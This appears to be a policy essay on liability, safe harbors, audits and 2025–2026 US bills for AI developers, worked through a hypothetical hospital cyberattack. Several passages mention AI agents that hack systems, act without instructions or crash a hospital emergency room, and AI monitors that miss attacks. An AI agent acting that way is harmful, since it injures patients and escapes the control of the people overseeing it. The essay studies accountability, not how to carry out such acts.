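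How a developer releases a model also affects the evidence. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, its records may show that criminals used it, but if anyone can download the model, victims may never be able to prove this. A developer concerned only with avoiding lawsuits might therefore offer the model for download, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a court could at least hold that choice against the developer if the victims could show which model the criminals had used.

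Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer that caused harm had not looked for it or had not hired independent evaluators. This would make ignorance more expensive, but he doubts that any such change would fully solve the problem.

Even a developer that wanted to reduce its liability would do too little safety research, because competitors can use the results for free. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI calls safety research a public good for this reason, though its author is otherwise very optimistic about liability. Suppose a $10 million study would save one developer $4 million in damages and its competitors $20 million. Making each company pay for its own harm would not persuade the first developer to fund the study, but a public grant or a joint research programme could.

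### Where regulation in advance does better

A regulator can act before a catastrophe that the developer could never pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, it could require the $200 million safety programme before release and block the model if the developer refused. Although he defends negligence as the best basis for liability, he concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate their risks and give independent experts the power to check that they do.

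Regulation can also produce information that no single lawsuit will. Schwarcz and Wolff note that for years companies had no duty to report most cyber incidents other than breaches of personal data. Insurers therefore had little data and were unprepared for the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff support California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report on risks and safeguards and limits penalties to $1 million even for major incidents. A penalty that small would hardly deter a leading developer, so the law's value depends mostly on the reports.

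Regulators often do not know which safeguards work either, and a fixed rule can soon become outdated. A required catch rate of 99%, for example, could produce more false alarms than hospital staff can handle. It would be safer to require developers to test their monitors, report the results and keep the records. Hospitals could then compare products before buying, and a court could later judge whether a developer had left out a precaution that was worth its cost.

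## Safe harbors and liability bills

A developer that tests its monitor, reports the results and keeps the records can still lose in court if a jury decides it should have done more. A safe harbor reduces that uncertainty by protecting a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. The Biden administration proposed one for software makers in 2023, as Dempsey described. Some recent AI bills would create safe harbors for developers, while others would make them easier to sue.

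### The parts of a safe harbor

A legislature has to decide which companies qualify for a safe harbor, what standard they must meet, who checks, how much protection they get and how they can lose it. The amount of protection matters most to victims. Suppose a developer's carelessness causes its monitor to miss an attack on several hospitals, and the resulting delays in treatment injure 100 patients. Each patient's losses come to $2 million, and a jury would add $1 million per patient in punitive damages.

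| Protection for the developer | What each patient receives |
|---|---|
| None | $3 million |
| No punitive damages | $2 million |
| No punitive damages, and a $50 million cap on all claims together | $500,000 |
| A presumption that the developer was careful | $3 million if she overcomes the presumption, otherwise nothing |
| Immunity | Nothing |

A patient suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption against her is less harsh than it looks. Its effect depends on how much evidence she needs to overcome it.

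Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 creates a fairly simple safe harbor. It gives qualifying businesses a complete defence to tort claims that poor security led to a breach of personal information, but not to contract claims. To qualify, a business needs a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. For a hospital, the federal rules on the security of health records also count. Nobody certifies the business in advance, so it has to prove its compliance in court. When a framework changes, businesses have a year to conform to the new version.

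In the hospital case, this law would mainly protect the hospital. Patients whose records were stolen might lose their claims against it, although a patient harmed by delayed treatment could still sue. The law would not affect the hospital's contract claim against the developer. Some state AI bills would offer a similar safe harbor to companies that follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

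### Dempsey's minimum standard and safe harbor

Dempsey argues in *Standards for Software Liability* that no existing framework for secure software development is definite enough to settle who should pay. These frameworks describe how a company should develop software, but a court also needs to know what is wrong with the product. He thinks warranty, negligence and product liability law all lead to the same question: "How buggy is too buggy?"

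His answer has two parts. The first is a minimum standard for the product itself, similar to a building code. It would draw on existing lists of known defects, including the common software weaknesses that the research non-profit MITRE tracks under a government contract. A company whose product fell below the minimum could not excuse itself by pointing to careful procedures. The second is a safe harbor for less obvious flaws, which would protect a company that had followed a sound development process.

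According to Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), Dempsey's proposal sorts flaws into three groups. Vendors should find the easy flaws and cannot reasonably be expected to find the hardest, so the safe harbor matters most for those in between.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how the minimum standard could work, because MITRE's list includes the type of error that caused it. Delta would not have needed to prove gross negligence if a law had made such errors a basis for liability. But the law would have to avoid the gap that Musser criticises and cover accidental crashes as well as attacks.

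For a monitor, the minimum standard could require it to warn the hospital when it stops receiving data and to detect a published set of well-known attacks without exceeding a stated false alarm rate. If the monitor lost contact with half the hospital's computers and gave no warning, the developer would be liable however good its procedures were. If the monitor missed a new kind of intrusion, the developer could use the safe harbor by showing that it had tested each update and investigated earlier misses. This division is sensible, but somebody would have to keep the set of attacks up to date.

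### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress has already created a safe harbor for sellers of protective technology. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it worried that the threat of enormous lawsuits would keep useful products off the market. The *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approve products and services meant to prevent, detect or limit the harm from terrorism. DHS considers whether a product works, how much liability its seller faces, and whether the seller would probably withhold it without protection.

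The Act has two main levels of protection. A product that receives the first, called designation, has these advantages in lawsuits over a terrorist attack:

- Only federal courts can hear the claims.
- Victims cannot receive punitive damages.
- The seller pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own share of responsibility.
- Courts subtract whatever victims receive from other sources, such as insurance.
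- The seller's total liability cannot exceed the insurance that DHS requires it to carry.

The seller doesn't have to buy more insurance than it can reasonably get without distorting the price of its product, so a cheap product could have a low liability cap. Designation typically lasts five years and is renewable, according to DHS. A more limited designation, for products still in testing, lasts up to three years.

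The second level, certification, adds the government contractor defence, which normally shields companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Under the Act, courts presume this defence applies even if the customer is a private business. A victim can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving DHS information during the review. A seller that honestly reported its test results, then learned a year after certification that its product misses half of all new attacks, would keep the presumption even if it did nothing.

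This protection applies only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. The attack must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to certain American aircraft or ships elsewhere) and use methods intended to cause "mass destruction, injury or other loss". A political motive is not part of the definition, so a ransomware attack on hospitals could arguably qualify.

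The DHS information sheet *SAFETY Act* lists cybersecurity technologies among the products the Act covers, and the law firm Pillsbury has described the Act as a possible defence for companies facing ransomware claims. In 2015 the security company FireEye obtained certification under the Act for products that detect cyberattacks.

No secretary is publicly known to have made the required determination for any attack. Inside Government Contracts (2015) noted that the Act's protections had not been tested in court. The closest test followed the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, argued that the Act barred victims' claims because a security contractor at the concert had certified services. The secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, and no court decided whether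 the Act applied.

There is therefore little evidence about how the Act would affect victims. It may still have encouraged companies to sell protective products, since sellers value liability protection even if they hope never to use it, but the absence of payouts doesn't show that it did.

### An AI version in the hospital case

Suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI safety products, triggered by a major cyberattack instead of terrorism. The developer gets its monitor approved and buys $50 million of insurance. The criminals then attack the hospital, and the monitor misses them because the developer was careless.

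The SAFETY Act requires sellers and their customers to sign mutual waivers, under which each bears its own losses from an attack, including losses from interrupted business. If the AI law copied this rule, the hospital would bear its whole $40 million loss and be worse off than under an ordinary contract with a $500,000 liability cap.

Patients would not have signed a waiver, so they could still sue, but they would have to share the $50 million with everyone else injured in the same attack. If the monitor had the higher level of protection, patients would probably get nothing from its developer unless the developer had misled the government during the review.

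A liability cap is more troubling when the developer's own model carried out the attack. The SAFETY Act's cap applies to "all claims against a Seller" arising from an attack that its approved product was meant to defend against, so the developer could argue that the cap also covers claims about the model. Selling an approved safety product would then reduce its liability for the dangerous model. The Act does not protect anyone who knowingly takes part in an attack, but a developer that carelessly failed to close the criminals' account would not fall under this exception. An AI law should limit the protection to claims about the approved monitor.

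It would also be harder to argue that AI developers need such protection before they will offer safety products, because Anthropic gives its monitor to customers and OpenAI sells code scanning without it. The argument is stronger for a small security company that could not survive one large lawsuit.

### Bills that would limit liability

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with the support of the non-profit Fathom, proposed that the attorney general approve private, independent bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injury and property damage. That protection would not have covered most of the hospital's financial loss. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

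Competition among certifiers could produce better tests, but a certifier that rejected too many models might lose its customers, like a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates.

The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from many civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their system while serving a client and the system makes a mistake. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model's design and known weaknesses, and update that information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new way the model fails. Reckless developers would get no immunity.

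The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tentatively endorsed the RISE Act but worried that a company could keep its secrets by accepting ordinary liability instead. The bill would have little effect in the hospital case, because the monitor's users are mostly security staff, not licensed professionals advising clients. It could matter if a doctor relied on the developer's model for a diagnosis.

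In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's report on the draft focuses on testing and the government's power to block dangerous models, not on damages. The draft would also override some state laws and, depending on its final wording, could affect liability rules such as California's AB 316. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state law.

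### Bills that would extend liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when those systems cause harm. PolicyRisk lists the grounds for a claim as careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and products that were dangerous when sold. The bill would also treat a violation of a safety law as a defect and let juries infer a defect after some incidents.

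The bill defines AI systems broadly enough to include tools that help make decisions, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This definition would probably cover the monitor as well as the model, so the hospital could have a claim even after an outside attack. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which the hospital might use to challenge the cap in its contract. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the committee's summary.

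Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supported the bill as a way to make safety a standard feature of AI products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

The bill gained cosponsors in 2026 but had not become law. At the start of August, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected federal AI bills listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent (Steptoe, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a wide-ranging Senate bill with similar liability rules that expressly covers financial harm. The main obstacle to the hospital's tort claim is that its harm is financial.

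### The Senate debate after the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 intrusion gave liability bills new momentum. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in mid-September senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty alone would not compensate the hospital, but the developer's answers could later become evidence in a lawsuit.

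*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley summarized his position at a September 30 hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". His examples included an AI agent that crashes a hospital emergency room. He and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators of agents would be liable for knowingly reckless use.

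Reports differ on whether the bill had been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported only plans to introduce it.

The anti-hacking law already lets some victims sue hackers for revenue lost when their systems go down. But it rules out suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Congress would have to change or override this exclusion to let hospitals sue a developer for careless safeguards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing hacking laws can also be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors must prove intent. He suggested letting victims sue under the anti-hacking law and making developers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths.

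Representative Lori Trahan went further in her draft CLAIM Act, released in October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies.

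The Trump administration also speaks in favour of liability, but mainly as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reported. Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law is enough. Gabriel Weil disagrees, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said that it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation to raise safety standards but did not endorse his liability proposal.

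Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The table shows how each might affect the hospital's claim.

| Proposal | Own-model version | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Little effect | Little effect |
| AI LEAD Act | Possible claims over the model and the monitor | Possible claim over the monitor |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Possible claim if the safeguards were unreasonable | No new claim |
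| CLAIM Act draft | Possible claim without proof of carelessness | Probably no new claim |

The two newest proposals deal with harm done by a developer's own agents, not with a monitor's failure to stop someone else's agents. In the hospital's case, they would therefore treat own-model harm more strictly, which existing law mostly does not do. The own-model entries still depend on how the final bills treat an agent instructed by criminals, because Congress was responding mainly to agents that acted without instructions.

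### Whether safe harbors reward care

The main argument for a safe harbor is that juries make mistakes. Suppose again that the better monitor costs an extra $300,000 a year and cuts the chance of the attack from 2% to 1%, but that there is no liability cap. If the attack succeeds, juries would find the developer careless 50% of the time if it had supplied the ordinary monitor, and 30% of the time even if it had supplied the better one.

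| Developer's choice | Developer's yearly cost | Expected loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitor, no safe harbor | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Better monitor, no safe harbor | $420,000 | $400,000 |
| Better monitor, which qualifies for immunity | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Ordinary monitor with $100,000 of paperwork, which qualifies for immunity | $100,000 | $760,000 |

Without a safe harbor, the developer chooses the ordinary monitor because the better one does too little to protect the developer from an unfair verdict. A safe harbor that requires the better monitor leads the developer to choose it, which halves the expected loss. But if the attack still succeeds, the hospital gets no compensation.

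A weak safe harbor can be worse than none. If it requires only a written programme that cuts the chance of an attack to 1.9%, the developer chooses that programme. The expected loss then falls by only $40,000, and the hospital loses any right to compensation.

Even a good standard can weaken over time. Ohio's one-year grace period may suit an ordinary company's security programme, but attackers using AI can change their methods much faster. A five-year designation would suit a physical barrier better than a monitor that its developer updates every week. A developer with immunity would also have little legal reason to make cheap improvements beyond what the standard requires.

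On the other hand, a safe harbor could weaken developers' incentive to avoid looking for danger. If a developer kept its protection only by recording and reporting missed attacks, it would have more to lose by hiding them. Smaller companies would also benefit from knowing what the law required, provided they could afford to prove they had complied.

### Developers that help write the standard

A developer that sells safety products could influence the standard and then sell the tool that meets it. The government will need advice from developers, and the standard may favour their products even if nobody intends it to.

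Suppose the developer's monitor catches 99% of familiar attacks but only 60% of new ones, while a competitor's catches 93% of both. To qualify for the safe harbor, a monitor must catch 95% of attacks in an official test. If only 5% of the test attacks are new, the developer's monitor passes with about 97% and the competitor's fails. If half are new, the developer's monitor catches only 79.5%, well below the competitor's 93%. Whoever chooses the mix of attacks therefore strongly influences which company hospitals buy from.

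Existing laws already give companies some of this influence. Under the SAFETY Act, DHS reviews whether a product meets the seller's own specifications, and it considers safety and hazard analyses that the seller conducts. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) criticizes AI safety laws more broadly. California requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but the developers decide which dangers to measure and what level of risk is acceptable. If such a framework became the standard for a safe harbor, a developer could gain legal protection by following rules it wrote itself.

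Security companies have a similar interest in standards. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for using AI agents securely, including tamper-proof records of what agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reports that the bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The records would help accident investigators whoever sold the software, so this support doesn't make the bill a bad idea, but it is a reason to have someone other than security companies write the detailed requirements.

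Hawley suspects AI companies of similar motives. According to LaCasse, Hawley complained at the September hearing that they asked for regulation but "want to write all the regulations".

### Audits, certification and reliance on one's own product

An independent audit would reduce a developer's control over the evidence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have one every year, starting in 2028. A legislature could make passing the audit a condition of a safe harbor. But if the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, the developer still sets the standard, so the auditor would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

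The auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays it. A public body could assign auditors and charge developers a fee, so that auditors would not lose work for being strict. Auditors would also need enough access to find problems the developer had missed. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, proposed giving qualified outside researchers the same access as employees throughout development. Such access would be more useful than a review of documents, though small developers might struggle to pay for it.

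Public certification prevents developers from choosing a lenient certifier. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) has proposed an FTC registry of trusted AI agents, with a process fast enough to approve new services and restrict harmful ones. Warner introduced the proposal as a bill in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But officials would have to recruit people who understand the products and can review each version before it becomes outdated. If reviews were slow, either hospitals would have to wait for useful updates, or developers would release updates without review and the certificate would describe an older version of the product.

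A third safeguard would stop a developer from qualifying for a safe harbor by relying on its own safety product. Microsoft's copyright commitment already requires some customers to keep its protective filters on. That is reasonable for a voluntary promise, but a public safe harbor that required the developer's own monitor would steer hospitals towards that monitor. The law should state what a monitor must achieve and accept any product that an independent tester finds good enough.

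The exclusion should cover only safety products the developer sells or supplies separately. A developer should still get credit for its built-in safeguards, which no competitor can supply. In the own-model version, the developer could show a court that its monitor was part of the care it had taken, but selling the hospital that monitor would not automatically protect it from liability for the model.

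The safest protection would be a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which patients could overcome with evidence of carelessness. It would cover only the version of the monitor that the independent tester examined, and later updates would need at least a quick retest on current attacks. The developer would lose the presumption if it concealed missed attacks or left a known weakness uncorrected without good reason. This rule would still give small security companies some certainty, especially if a public body paid for their tests.
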